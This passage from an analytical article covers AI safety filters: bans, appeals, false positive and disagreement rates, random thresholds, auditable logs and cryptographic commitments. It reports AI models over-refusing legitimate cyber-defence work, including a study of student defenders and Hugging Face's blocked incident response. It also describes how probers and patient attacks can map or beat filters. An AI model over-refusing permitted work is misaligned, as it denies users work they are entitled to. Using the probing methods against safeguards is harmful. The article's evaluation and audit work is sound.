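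OpenAI's answer is a "safety identifier", an optional, stable code that the business attaches to each end user's requests. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation if the business doesn't use these codes, but may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings, if it does. *Safety checks* also asks businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so the business's own sign-up process determines *c*. The same guide says OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual identifier, which is a severe penalty for a false positive.

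### Warnings, suspensions, bans and appeals

According to OpenAI's guide for GPT-5 and later models, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests receives an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. For the specialised cybersecurity models, OpenAI may suspend access temporarily, and a user who can't wait for the seven-day period to end can ask its support staff to restore access sooner.

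Suspected plans for violence get a faster response. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review flagged accounts in context and aim to revoke access immediately if they find an offence that warrants a ban. The company may also ban the person's other accounts and try to detect new ones, and it allows appeals.

Anthropic warns users whose prompts seem to violate its policy. For businesses that use its models through software, the warnings depend on how much violating behaviour occurs across the whole account, so shared accounts raise the same problem here. Banned users must log in to reach the appeal form, and they can usually export or delete their data. If Anthropic pauses an organisation, its members can request a review.

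Anthropic also publishes counts:

- In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals.
- In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million. Users filed 52,000 appeals and won 1,700 of them, according to No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign page that reproduces the company's figures.
- In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 of its 11.4 million bans.

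The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11% in half a year. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as bans increased, or its reviewers may have become better at finding them. The counts alone aren't enough to tell which.

The 42,000 reversals are about 0.4% of the bans. This is best read as the minimum share of mistakes, because some wrongly banned people never appeal. If mistakes were as common among the other bans as among the appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistaken. That is probably far too high, since people who run thousands of disposable accounts have little reason to appeal. These figures also don't measure the filters' error rate, because Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its location rules and terms of service too.

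An appeal against a seven-day lockout doesn't help if the reply takes more than a week, and Anthropic's appeals page has carried a notice that replies are taking longer than normal. A temporary lockout at least ends by itself, but a wrongly banned user stays banned unless a reviewer reverses the ban.

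## Measuring what legitimate users pay

Counts of bans and appeals include only people who lost their accounts, but far more people have a single request blocked. To find out how its filter affects them, a service has to measure how often the filter blocks legitimate requests (the false positive rate), how often the same request would get a different decision on a second try (the disagreement rate), and how well users can predict what it will block (predictability). Companies mostly publish only false positive rates, in forms that are hard to compare.

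### Taking the false positive rate

Calculating the false positive rate requires knowing which requests are legitimate, and a million requests are too many to review by hand. Services therefore tend to report the share of all traffic that the filter blocks, which is close to the false positive rate when misuse is rare. In the earlier example, with 100 harmful requests and a million legitimate ones, the filter blocks 0.309% of traffic, and its false positive rate is 0.300%. If 10,000 harmful requests arrive instead and the filter catches 9,000, it blocks 1.2% of traffic, about four times the false positive rate.

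Reviewers can correct for this by reading a random sample of blocked requests and estimating what proportion were legitimate. Business customers have an easier method, because they know their own staff's work is authorised and can count every block as a false positive. *The safety penalty*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, advises organisations to track how often AI models refuse them.

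A service should also calculate the rate for each group of users, by subject or type of work, because an average hides the specialists who get most of the blocks. This is difficult for small groups. If the filter blocks none of *n* legitimate requests from a group, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. Showing that a group's rate is below 0.05% therefore takes about 6,000 legitimate requests with no blocks.

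A filter's block rate can be very different per session and per request. Anthropic gave its figure of under 5% at the launch of Fable 5 as a share of sessions. If a session has 50 requests and the filter blocks 0.1% of them independently, it interrupts 4.9% of sessions. A session rate of about 5% could also come from one-request sessions in which the filter blocks one request in 20.

### What Anthropic's published rates measure

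*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, its filters against weapons requests, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The rise amounts to 19 conversations, and Anthropic described it as not statistically significant.

The 0.05% figure for the successor comes from a shadow deployment, in which a new filter runs on live traffic without blocking anything. The deployment covered traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This method can measure what a new threshold would block, but not how people would respond, such as by rewording their requests or giving up.

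Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries. But the 0.05% counts every flagged query, harmful ones included, so the rate for harmless queries is probably a little lower. The 0.38% counts conversations instead of queries, and on different traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also list production refusal rates for four designs that they tested themselves:

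| Design | Production queries refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test queries | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate filters for prompts and answers | 0.073% | 0.0187 | 100 |
| One filter that reads prompt and answer together | 0.038% | 0.0089 | 150 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 0.036% | 0.0088 | 27.8 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 0.0051 | 3.5 |

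On this comparison, the final system's refusal rate is about a third lower than the older design's. The final system refuses more traffic than two of the designs it replaced, which seems reasonable given that it has fewer weaknesses and needs much less computation. Cunningham and colleagues had calibrated the earlier designs to refuse about 0.1% of the WildChat conversations, but those designs refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of real traffic. A false positive rate depends on the traffic as well as the filter, so a designer can't expect a rate measured on a public dataset to hold in deployment.

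All these figures are averages over everyone who uses Claude, most of whom never ask about anything near a weapon.

### Refusals among student cyber defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), from the AI data company Scale AI, is the best study of a heavily affected group. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B on 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate by design, so there was no need to label requests as legitimate or harmful.

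The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (making a computer's settings more secure), 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for log analysis. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of other requests.

Telling the model that the work was authorised didn't help. Requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the rest. When the researchers removed those mentions, the rate fell to 13.7%, though some of that fall could be ordinary variation, since models often answer the same prompt differently the second time. There is some reason to refuse such requests, because an attacker can type the same claim. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, argues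 that authorisation should reach the model as a signal from the system and not as text in the prompt. Verified access programmes try to provide such a signal.

These are refusals by the models themselves and not blocks by a filter with a threshold, so the 12.2% gives no estimate of any filter's false positive rate. It is also probably too high. The researchers detected refusals by searching the answers for set phrases, and they counted vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional as well as outright refusals. When three of them read 200 answers, they found refusals in 35%, while the automatic search had found them in 50%. (A sample in which half the answers were refusals can't be a cross-section of a set with 12.2%, so there's no simple way to correct the main figure.)

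All three models are from 2024 and long out of date, but the study still gives a good idea of how unevenly refusals can be spread within a single profession.

### Flagged sessions at Snowflake

Snowflake, a cloud data company, published a review of sessions flagged by its own detector, which reads whole AI agent sessions and looks for people using the agents for cyber misuse. Of 610 flagged sessions from inside the company, reviewers confirmed 21, marked 2 as candidates, and found that 26 needed more context. The other 561 were authorised engineering or security work.

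Between 3.4% and 8.0% of the flags were correct, depending on how the 28 open cases turn out. That is about what the base-rate arithmetic predicts for rare misuse, and close to the example filter, where 3% of blocks are correct. Snowflake found that an action's apparent suspiciousness and the model's confidence were poor substitutes for knowing the context.

The review doesn't give a false positive rate, because calculating one requires knowing how many legitimate sessions the detector did not flag. If the 561 came out of 10,000 legitimate sessions, the rate would be 5.6%. If they came out of a million, it would be 0.056%. The figures also come from Snowflake's description of a product it is building, and the company warns that they do not represent production accuracy.

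### What security researchers complain about

After Fable 5 launched in 2026, SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported that security researchers were finding benign tasks blocked, including Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force. Anthropic had warned of this in its announcement, describing the safeguards as stricter than ideal. Etay Maor of the security firm Cato Networks told the magazine that such protections slow attackers down but probably won't stop those with time and money. If so, the safeguards that block legitimate users' work only delay those attackers.

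The most widely reported complaint came in July from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. An autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems, and its staff needed to reconstruct the agent's actions from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff first sent the material to leading commercial models, whose guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on their own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days.

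In Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says defenders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code or get their account flagged in the middle of an attack. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, used the case to argue against limiting American models. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* quotes Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, contrasting an attacker's unrestricted agent with a defender whose tools refuse to work. Schneier's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* calls attempts to control what models will answer futile, since people can run other models themselves.

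Delangue's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in promoting that lesson. His company's disclosure is more careful and says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The disclosure also blames guardrails in general, without distinguishing filters from the models' own refusals.

The episode would barely change the false positive rate, because a few hundred blocked requests are a tiny share of millions, even though they all belonged to one urgent job. A designer would learn more by counting the jobs the filter stopped and measuring how long each delay lasted. Charges for blocked requests are easier to count. To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that its filters stop before the model has produced any output. It does this only for biology, distillation and the development of frontier language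 models, where its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. A legitimate user blocked in one of these areas pays for the request without getting an answer.

### The disagreement rate

A random band adds a burden that fixed filters don't impose. Suppose the filter blocks a request with probability *p* and makes a fresh draw each time. It blocks the first try and passes the second with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and passes the first and blocks the second with the same probability. The chance of two different answers is therefore

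2*p*(1 − *p*).

This is one half at the centre of the band, where *p* is ½, and falls to zero at both ends. Across a linear band, *p* takes every value from 0 to 1 equally often, and the average of 2*p*(1 − *p*) is 1 − ⅔, or one third. In the band from 60 to 80 on the example filter there are 6,000 legitimate requests per million, and a third of them is 2,000, or 0.2% of the total. (More of them score in the lower half of the band, but the average is one third in each half, so this makes no difference.)

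The same calculation works for the other bands.

| Filter | False positives per million | Would get a different answer on a second try |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 68.75 | 3,500 | 0 |
| Linear band, 65 to 75 | 3,250 | 1,000 |
| Linear band, 60 to 80 | 3,500 | 2,000 |
| Raised cosine band, 60 to 80 | about 3,360 | 1,500 |
| Step band, 60 to 80 | 4,000 | 3,000 |

The disagreement rate rises in proportion to the number of legitimate requests inside the band. Narrowing the band therefore lowers the rate but makes the filter easier to probe. The raised cosine has a lower disagreement rate than the linear shape because it gives more scores a blocking probability close to 0 or 1.

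As with false positives, the average is a poor guide to how specialists are affected. In the earlier example, 30% of the toxicologist's requests score between 65 and 75. If those scores are spread evenly over that range, sending one of these requests twice gives two different answers 46% of the time. About one in seven of the toxicologist's requests would therefore get a different answer if sent again, compared with one in 500 for users in general.

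The service can resubmit a sample of requests unchanged and count how often the answer changes. If the true rate is 0.2%, estimating it to within roughly a tenth of its value takes about 50,000 pairs. Alternatively, because the service knows its own blocking curve, it can compute 2*p*(1 − *p*) for every logged request and take the average. The calculation takes far less computing, but only resubmission catches changes that the designer didn't intend, such as scores that vary with server load. The service must not count test submissions as flags, or it will lock out its own testers.

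Random blocking affects long tasks most. Suppose an AI agent takes ten steps for a legitimate user, and the filter scores each step 65. The fixed threshold of 70 allows all ten. The linear band blocks each step with a probability of 25%, so the agent has only a 6% chance of finishing without a block. If it resends every blocked step until it passes, it is blocked 3.3 times on average, which is more than a lockout at the third block would allow. Campbell and colleagues point out that an agent may be unable to rephrase a refused request and can fail without anyone noticing.

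Repeatable randomness makes the disagreement rate zero only for identical requests. Two wordings that score the same get different answers just as often as one request sent twice under fresh randomness, so a service that tested rewordings would again find about 2,000 disagreements per million. Rewording can also change a fixed filter's answer. If it moves a score up or down by one point at random, about 300 legitimate requests per million cross a threshold of 70. A service that uses repeatable randomness should also publish a rate for rewordings, because a rate of zero on identical requests would reassure users only about a rare case.

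### Predictability

A user who can predict a block can avoid wasting time, choose another tool or apply for verified access. To measure predictability, a service can give people requests from their own field, ask which ones the filter will block, and then submit the requests. Accuracy is a misleading summary, because someone who always answers "it will pass" is right 99.7% of the time on the example filter. The service should report the share of actual blocks that people predicted and the share of predicted blocks that happened.

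Randomness limits both the share of blocks that users can foresee and the share of predicted blocks that happen. Even a user who knew the linear band from 60 to 80 and the exact score of every request, which no real user does, could do no better than predict a block for every request scoring 70 or above. That makes 3,000 predicted blocks per million requests. The filter blocks 2,500 of those, plus 1,000 requests that score between 60 and 70, so the user foresees 71% of the blocks, and 83% of the predicted blocks happen. With a fixed threshold that the user knows, both figures would be 100%. Repeatable randomness has the same limits on the first try, since it makes a block predictable only after it has happened once.

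Real users do much worse because they don't know their scores. Campbell and colleagues predicted refusals from embeddings of the request text with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83. When they used only what a user could easily notice, namely attack-related words and statements of authorisation, the area was 0.57, not much better than guessing. The models had refused about a third of the ten requests most similar in meaning to a refused one, so a defender who avoided similar questions after a refusal would mostly have given up questions the models would have answered.

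The companies have not made it easy for users to predict when safeguards will affect their work. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers couldn't readily tell whether Fable 5 or its weaker substitute had answered them, and the rate of substitution varied greatly between benchmarks, reaching 100% on ProgramBench. Kelly, writing on a software vendor's blog, quotes OpenAI's honest warning in September that its Astra safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity, but users can't plan around this warning.

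Making a filter more predictable can also raise its false positive rate. According to the statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic could target its hidden Fable 5 safeguard more narrowly than a visible one, and so expected very few false positives. The visible version probably blocks more legitimate requests, but programs that use the model now receive a reason with each refusal. These reasons help both legitimate users and people probing the filter predict what it will block.

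### Whether a random block is unfair

Suppose two toxicologists send equally innocent questions that both score 75, and the random band blocks one of them. The traditional objection is that like cases should be treated alike. On this view, people who decide things for others owe them reasons, and the random draw, the only difference between the two cases, does not count as one.

Creel and Hellman (2022) conclude in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that arbitrary algorithmic decisions are a moral problem when the same algorithm, or several built on the same data, shuts a person out of a broad range of opportunities for no good reason, but not merely because they are arbitrary. A filter with a fixed threshold can do this. If a researcher's usual question scores 72 and the threshold is 68.75, every service that uses the filter will block the question every time. The linear band, with the same number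 of false positives overall, would let it through 40% of the time.

A fixed filter's consistent errors may themselves result from chance, which complicates the defense that such errors have a cause someone can find and correct. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) reported in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* that models which detect toxic posts equally well on average can give opposite verdicts on the same post, because of differences as small as the random numbers used to start training. Those models are now old, but modern filters also learn from examples, and their makers retrain them. On a borderline request, a fixed filter's answer may depend on chance during training, and the company then applies that answer to everyone.

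The principle of treating like cases alike can even favour a band. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned it into a condition on odds: the chances that two people face should differ by no more than the people do. For a filter with blocking curve *p*(*s*), this means that for some constant *L*,

|*p*(*s*₁) − *p*(*s*₂)| ≤ *L* × |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

A fixed threshold can't satisfy the condition for any constant *L*, because arbitrarily close scores, such as 69.99 and 70.01, can lead to opposite answers. The linear band satisfies it with *L* = 1/20, so the probabilities of being blocked for two requests one point apart differ by at most 5 percentage points. Critics answer that people are affected by the outcome rather than its probability, and that a blocked toxicologist gains nothing from having had a fair chance. The condition also depends on a good measure of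 how similar two cases are. Here that measure is the filter's own score, which is wrong in a false positive.

The strongest arguments for lotteries come from work on allocating scarce goods. Broome (1990), in *Fairness*, argues that people's claims should be met in proportion to their strength. When a good can't be divided, such as a donated kidney, a lottery at least gives everyone with a claim a chance of getting it. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) extend this argument to machine learning in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. They argue that always choosing the people with the highest scores ignores everyone else's claims.

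An AI model's answers aren't scarce, since helping one toxicologist doesn't stop the service from helping another. But a service can tolerate only so many missed attacks. If it can accept the risk of passing only some borderline requests, it has to choose among them, and the argument for a lottery applies. A fixed rule passes the requests with the lowest scores, which makes sense if a request at 68 really is safer than one at 72, but not if the difference is mostly noise. A service can test this by having reviewers label blocked and passed requests on both sides of the threshold. If harmful requests are no more common at 72 than at 68, the fixed rule is no better than a lottery for choosing between requests with those scores.

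Randomness spreads errors more evenly only among people near the threshold. The toxicologist with 30% of requests between 65 and 75 has 18.75% of all requests blocked under the fixed threshold of 68.75, and 15% under the band. An ordinary user, whose requests almost never score above 60, has almost none blocked under either. The band shifts blocks from some borderline users to others, and specialists still get most of them.

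Verification would help that toxicologist far more, because a threshold of 94 for verified users would let through all of those borderline requests. Random thresholds appeal mainly to people who can't get verified, such as an independent researcher with no employer to vouch for them. For these users, a 40% chance of an answer is better than a certain refusal.

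## Keeping the decisions testable and auditable

When a blocked user appeals or a regulator doubts a published error rate, someone has to reconstruct what the filter did. If the threshold is fixed, the score and the threshold are enough. If the threshold is partly random and also depends on the user's trust level and earlier flags, the operator needs to record all of these as well. Randomness also lets the operator blame any bad decision on chance.

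### What an auditor has to establish

The best guide to this problem predates modern language models. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, consider how computer systems that choose people for tax audits, airport searches and visas can prove that they follow their own rules. They call the minimum standard procedural regularity, and it has four conditions:

- The same rule produced every decision.
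- The operator fixed and recorded the rule before knowing whom it would affect.
- Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
- No interested party controls the random inputs.

Randomness makes the last two hard to meet, because any outcome that a random process could have produced is consistent with its design. In the linear band from 60 to 80, a request that scores 61 has a 5% chance of being blocked. If the filter blocks a critic's harmless question at that score, the operator can call it bad luck, and nobody can prove otherwise from that one case. A dishonest operator could also repeat the draw until it produced a block, which would take 20 draws on average and almost no computing time.

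According to Kroll and colleagues, the software for the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which grants 50,000 permanent residence visas a year, apparently took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would have produced different winners and reading the code could not confirm a past result. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors and lax management led the State Department to announce incorrect results. Some applicants suspected that the department favoured certain people, and winners risked reprisals at home from people who saw a win as a sign of secret collaboration with the United States.

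For a single filter decision, the auditor has to establish the score, the policy version, the user's trust level, the threshold in force after any flags, and the random draw. Procedural regularity doesn't guarantee a good policy, because a filter can apply an unfair threshold consistently.

### A log record that allows exact replay

The record below is for the request from the section on repeatable randomness that scored 75 and had a draw of 0.62.

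| Field | Example | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Submission number and time | 48,213,907 at 14:02 | Whether any records are missing |
| Fingerprint of the request | Hash of the normalised text | Whether the record belongs to this request |
| Scorer version and score | Version 12, 75.0 | Whether the scorer gives this score |
| Policy version | Hash of the rules and settings | Which rules applied at the time |
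| Trust level and flags | Unverified, one flag | Whether the user belonged in this band |
| Band in force | Linear, 60 to 80 | Whether the rules lead to this band |
| Key number and draw | Key 7, 0.62 | Whether the key gives this draw |
| Threshold and answer | 72.4, blocked | Whether the arithmetic is right |

To replay the decision, the auditor takes five steps:

1. Look up the policy version and confirm that it gives an unverified user with one flag the linear band from 60 to 80.
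2. Combine the fingerprint with key 7 and confirm that the draw is 0.62.
3. Calculate the threshold, 60 + 20 × 0.62 = 72.4.
4. Compare it with the score. Since 75 is above 72.4, the filter should have blocked the request.
5. Score the text again and confirm that the result is close to 75.

Using a hash as the policy version prevents the service from quietly editing the rules later, because any edit changes the hash. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) identifies each policy by a hash of its code and version number. It also warns that two requests with the same meaning can get different hashes if software encodes them differently. The policy should therefore specify how the service normalises a request before hashing it.

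With repeatable randomness, the service doesn't strictly need to store the draw, because the auditor can recompute it from the request and the key. Fresh random draws can't be recomputed, so the service has to store every one. Even then, a stored draw proves little, since the service could have recorded any number.

Kroll and colleagues describe how to avoid this by computing all the random values from one small recorded starting value, the seed. A filter can do the same by hashing the key together with the fingerprint and the submission number. An identical request still gets a new draw each time, so users notice no difference from fresh randomness, but the auditor can recompute every draw. The submission numbers must run without gaps, because otherwise the service could skip to a number that gives the answer it wants.

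The fifth step may not reproduce the score exactly, because a filter's scores can vary slightly with server load. The auditor should replay the decision from the recorded score and check the score separately, allowing for a small difference.

The record contains no text, so the service can keep it longer than the conversation. After the text is gone, the auditor can still complete the first four steps but has to take the score on trust, and a wrong score is the most likely reason for a false positive. A service that deletes conversations after 30 days should keep the text of blocked requests until the time for an appeal runs out. (A plain hash also lets anyone who holds the log test guesses about what a user typed, so the service should mix a secret value into the fingerprint.)

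### Proving that nobody picked the outcome

A service can rig a decision that passes every step of the replay by choosing a key that gives the result it wants. In the linear band, one key in four blocks a given request that scores 65. To block ten particular requests at that score, the service would have to try about 4¹⁰ keys, or roughly a million, which takes a computer seconds.

A cryptographic commitment prevents this. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a sealed envelope. The service publishes a short code that reveals nothing about the key (cryptographers call this hiding) but that no other key will match (binding). The procedure has five steps:

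1. The service generates a key and a random number *r*, and computes *c* = Hash(key, *r*).
2. It publishes *c* where everyone can see the date, along with a similar code for the policy, before it uses either.
3. It waits for a public random value that it doesn't control, and mixes that value into every draw.
4. It runs the filter with the key.
5. When it retires the key, it gives the key and *r* to the auditor, who recomputes *c* and then replays the decisions.

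The number *r* matters most for the policy. Without it, an outsider could hash every plausible band until one matched the published code.

The third step is easy to leave out, but without it, a service that knows how a certain researcher words questions could search for a key that gives that researcher bad draws before committing to it. A public value released after the commitment changes all the draws, so that search is useless. Users still can't predict the draws because they don't have the key. Kroll and colleagues suggest combining several sources of randomness. One possible source is the random data that NIST publishes every few minutes. Some people distrust it because NIST once standardised a random number generator that very likely contained a backdoor for the National Security Agency.

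A service could still destroy the key or refuse to reveal it. The auditor would then know that something was wrong, but not what. Kroll and colleagues point out that US courts may presume that deliberately destroyed evidence was unfavourable to the party that destroyed it, and an oversight body could do the same. A service could also publish a hundred commitments and open the most convenient one, so the rules should allow only one commitment per period, published in one place.

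Retired keys should go to the auditor but not to the public, because anyone with an old key can compute the threshold that applied to each of their past requests. A user who learns that the threshold was 72.4 when the filter blocked a request also learns that the request scored at least 72.4. A prober with a long history of requests would get a rough map of the scorer's outputs, and the scorer may still be in use. The map is much less useful if the service changes the scorer and the key together.

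A verifiable random function lets an auditor check a single decision without seeing the secret key. *RFC 9381*, a technical specification by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, describes it as the public-key version of a keyed hash. The service generates a secret key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key. For each request, it uses the secret key to compute a random-looking output and a short proof. Anyone with the public key, the request and the proof can confirm that the output is correct.

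The important property here is uniqueness, which means that nobody can produce valid proofs of two different outputs for the same public key and input. Goldberg and colleagues specify two families of verifiable random functions. The RSA family guarantees uniqueness only if the key's owner generated the key honestly, and they forbid using it where an adversary might have generated the key. The elliptic-curve family doesn't have this restriction if the designer chooses suitable settings. The auditor is checking the same service that generates the key, so the elliptic-curve family is the right choice. The service could still try many keys before publishing one, so the public random value is still necessary.

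The proof reveals the draw for one request, but draws for other requests stay unpredictable. If the filter attached a proof to every answer, a prober would learn a bound on the score each time, as with a retired key. It makes more sense to release proofs only to an auditor or during an appeal.

Both methods verify the random draw but not the score. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can cover the whole decision. The service would publish commitments to the policy, the inputs and the answer, and then prove that the committed policy turns those inputs into that answer. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing language model services, describes such proofs as needing much more computation than secure hardware, which runs at nearly normal speed but requires the auditor to trust the chip's design. A sensible compromise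 is probably to prove only the comparison with the threshold, which is a tiny calculation, and to check a sample of the scores.

Commitments also help with the scorer itself. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that they prevent a provider from passing an audit with one model and then deploying another. However, in the workflow the paper describes, the provider sees the audit data before committing to a model, which would let a dishonest provider tune the model to the test.

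### What to publish and what to keep secret

| Item | Who should have it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The odds (range and shape of the band) | Everyone | Announcing them can help deter attackers |
| Commitments and public keys | Everyone | They reveal nothing useful to a prober |
| The fact of a block and the policy behind it | The user | Legitimate users need it to appeal or change course |
| Scores and draws | The auditor | They show a prober how close a request came |
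| The key | Nobody outside the service until it retires | Anyone who has it can calculate the draw for a request before sending it |
| Main criteria for trust levels | Everyone | Users need to know what to document |
| Exact trust rules | The auditor | Some signals are easy to fake |

It is harder to decide whether to publish the exact trust rules. Kroll and colleagues accept that a tax authority has to hide some of the signs it looks for, or cheats would avoid them. They add that people tend to game signals that are easy to alter and weakly related to what the system is meant to measure. For a filter, this suggests keeping a rule about email addresses secret but publishing one about identity checks, since knowing that a passport check raises the threshold doesn't help anyone without a convincing passport.

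Keeping the rules secret also makes mistakes harder to find. Suppose a hidden rule lowers the threshold from 70 to 60 for anyone who connects through a privacy service, as 5% of legitimate users do. On the example filter, their false positive rate rises from 0.30% to 0.70%, but the average over all users rises only to 0.32%. Nobody outside the company would notice that change in a published rate, and the affected users could not know they were in a separate group. An auditor who can read the rule and split the log by trust level would see the mistake within minutes.

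Kroll and colleagues show that a company can prove, without revealing its decision rule, that its decision would have been the same if the person's gender were different. A service could offer the same kind of proof for nationality or choice of payment card, if its trust rules are simple enough to check this way.

### What testing costs

For a fixed filter, a tester needs one submission per input. A random filter has a pass rate for each input, which the tester has to estimate. The number of submissions needed to estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is about

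1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*².

Suppose a harmful request scores 79.8, so the linear band passes it 1% of the time. Measuring that rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 submissions. Testing 200 such requests this way takes about 300,000 submissions, compared with 200 for a fixed filter.

A tester has to send each input more than once, because the average from a single try can't distinguish between two very different filters. If one filter always passes the same 10% of inputs and another passes every input 10% of the time, both score 10% on the first try. After ten tries with fresh randomness, the first filter has still let through 10% of the inputs, while the second has let through 65% at least once. The benchmark results of Sun and colleagues also showed the need to retry.

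If the filter's randomness is repeatable, a tester who sends the same request 1,500 times gets the same answer every time, as they would from a fixed filter. The service can solve this by running a private copy of the filter with 1,500 different keys.

Auditing the filter is much easier for insiders who can see the scores than for public testers, who have to rely on its answers alone. The published curve gives the pass rate for each score, so the insiders only have to check the random draws. Among 10,000 logged requests that scored 65, the filter should have blocked about 2,500, and the count should fall within about 85 of that figure 95% of the time. A count of 2,800 would be strong evidence of a fault in the draws or of interference.

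Testers also need multiple accounts, because the filter changes in response to the test. If the service locks out an account at its third block, 1,500 submissions with a 1% pass rate use up about 495 accounts. If the threshold also tightens after each block, the tester will mostly be measuring a stricter filter than a new user would face. The service can exempt the tester from lockouts, but then the test leaves out part of the defence. The tester should run the test with and without lockouts, at each trust level.

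Some of the test accounts should be ones the service can't recognise, because a filter could treat known test accounts differently. This could be deliberate, as when Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests, or accidental, if someone had put the accounts on a list of trusted users.

The last requirement is to compare filters at the same false positive rate. Suppose the test set consists of harmful requests with scores spread evenly from 60 to 70. The linear band from 60 to 80 blocks 25% of them and the original fixed threshold of 70 blocks none, so the band looks much better. But a fixed threshold of 68.75, which has the same false positive rate as the band, blocks 12.5%, so half of the band's apparent gain came from blocking more legitimate requests.

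Matching the false positive rates also takes a lot of data. To measure a rate of 0.35% to within 0.02 percentage points, a tester needs about 335,000 legitimate requests. The service can avoid collecting new traffic by applying both filters to scores it has already logged.

Tests should also measure the filter separately from the model behind it. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the share of attacks that pass the filter, the share that end in a harmful answer, and the false positive rate. If the model refuses most harmful requests anyway, the share that end in a harmful answer can stay low even when the filter lets almost everything through.

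### Signs that a gain is only noise in the test

A random filter can look stronger than a fixed one only because its changing answers confuse the test. Several results should make a designer suspicious:

- **The gain shrinks with every retry.** Fresh randomness loses to repetition, so a result for a single try says little about a persistent attacker.
- **Two runs of the same test differ by as much as the gain.** With 200 inputs sent once each, a catch rate of 90% is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way.
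- **A frozen copy does just as well.** Lucas and colleagues advise testing a copy with fixed draws next to any random defence. If the copy is as strong, the protection comes from something else.
- **Attackers who see only the answers do much better against the frozen copy.** Lucas and colleagues suggest that this may reveal a weakness that the randomness had hidden.
- **A more patient version of an ordinary attack succeeds.** Gao and colleagues returned to five random image defences that earlier researchers had beaten by averaging out the randomness. An ordinary attack without averaging, set to take smaller steps, succeeded 96% to 100% of the time, in one case with a thirtieth of the computation.
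- **The random filter blocks more legitimate requests.** Some or all of the gain may then come from a stricter threshold.

The image defences are from 2022 or earlier, but the signs concern the test and not the classifier.

### What EU law asks for

Three EU laws affect how a provider has to explain and record these decisions, and none of them mentions random thresholds.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online intermediaries, and its Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires a hosting service to give "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts a user because the user's information is illegal or breaks its terms. Such restrictions include suspending the user's account or all or part of the service. The statement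 must include the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke, any use of automated means and the ways to challenge the decision. An automated system may write it.

Whether an AI chatbot is a hosting service is less clear. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission considers ChatGPT a hybrid service, which counts as a search engine because it can search the web for its users. Saved conversations and custom applications look more like hosting. Article 17 is therefore more likely to apply to a ban from a service that stores its users' conversations than to one blocked prompt, though a cautious provider would give reasons for both. The provider could give an honest reason without revealing a score, for example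 by telling the user that an automated filter, which relies partly on chance near its threshold, blocked the request under the biology policy.

Other DSA duties apply whether or not a service hosts content. Search engines must publish reports on their content moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that both the Commission and OpenAI have treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties for search engines since 2024. For a filter with a random band, the disagreement rate belongs in such a report next to the false positive rate.

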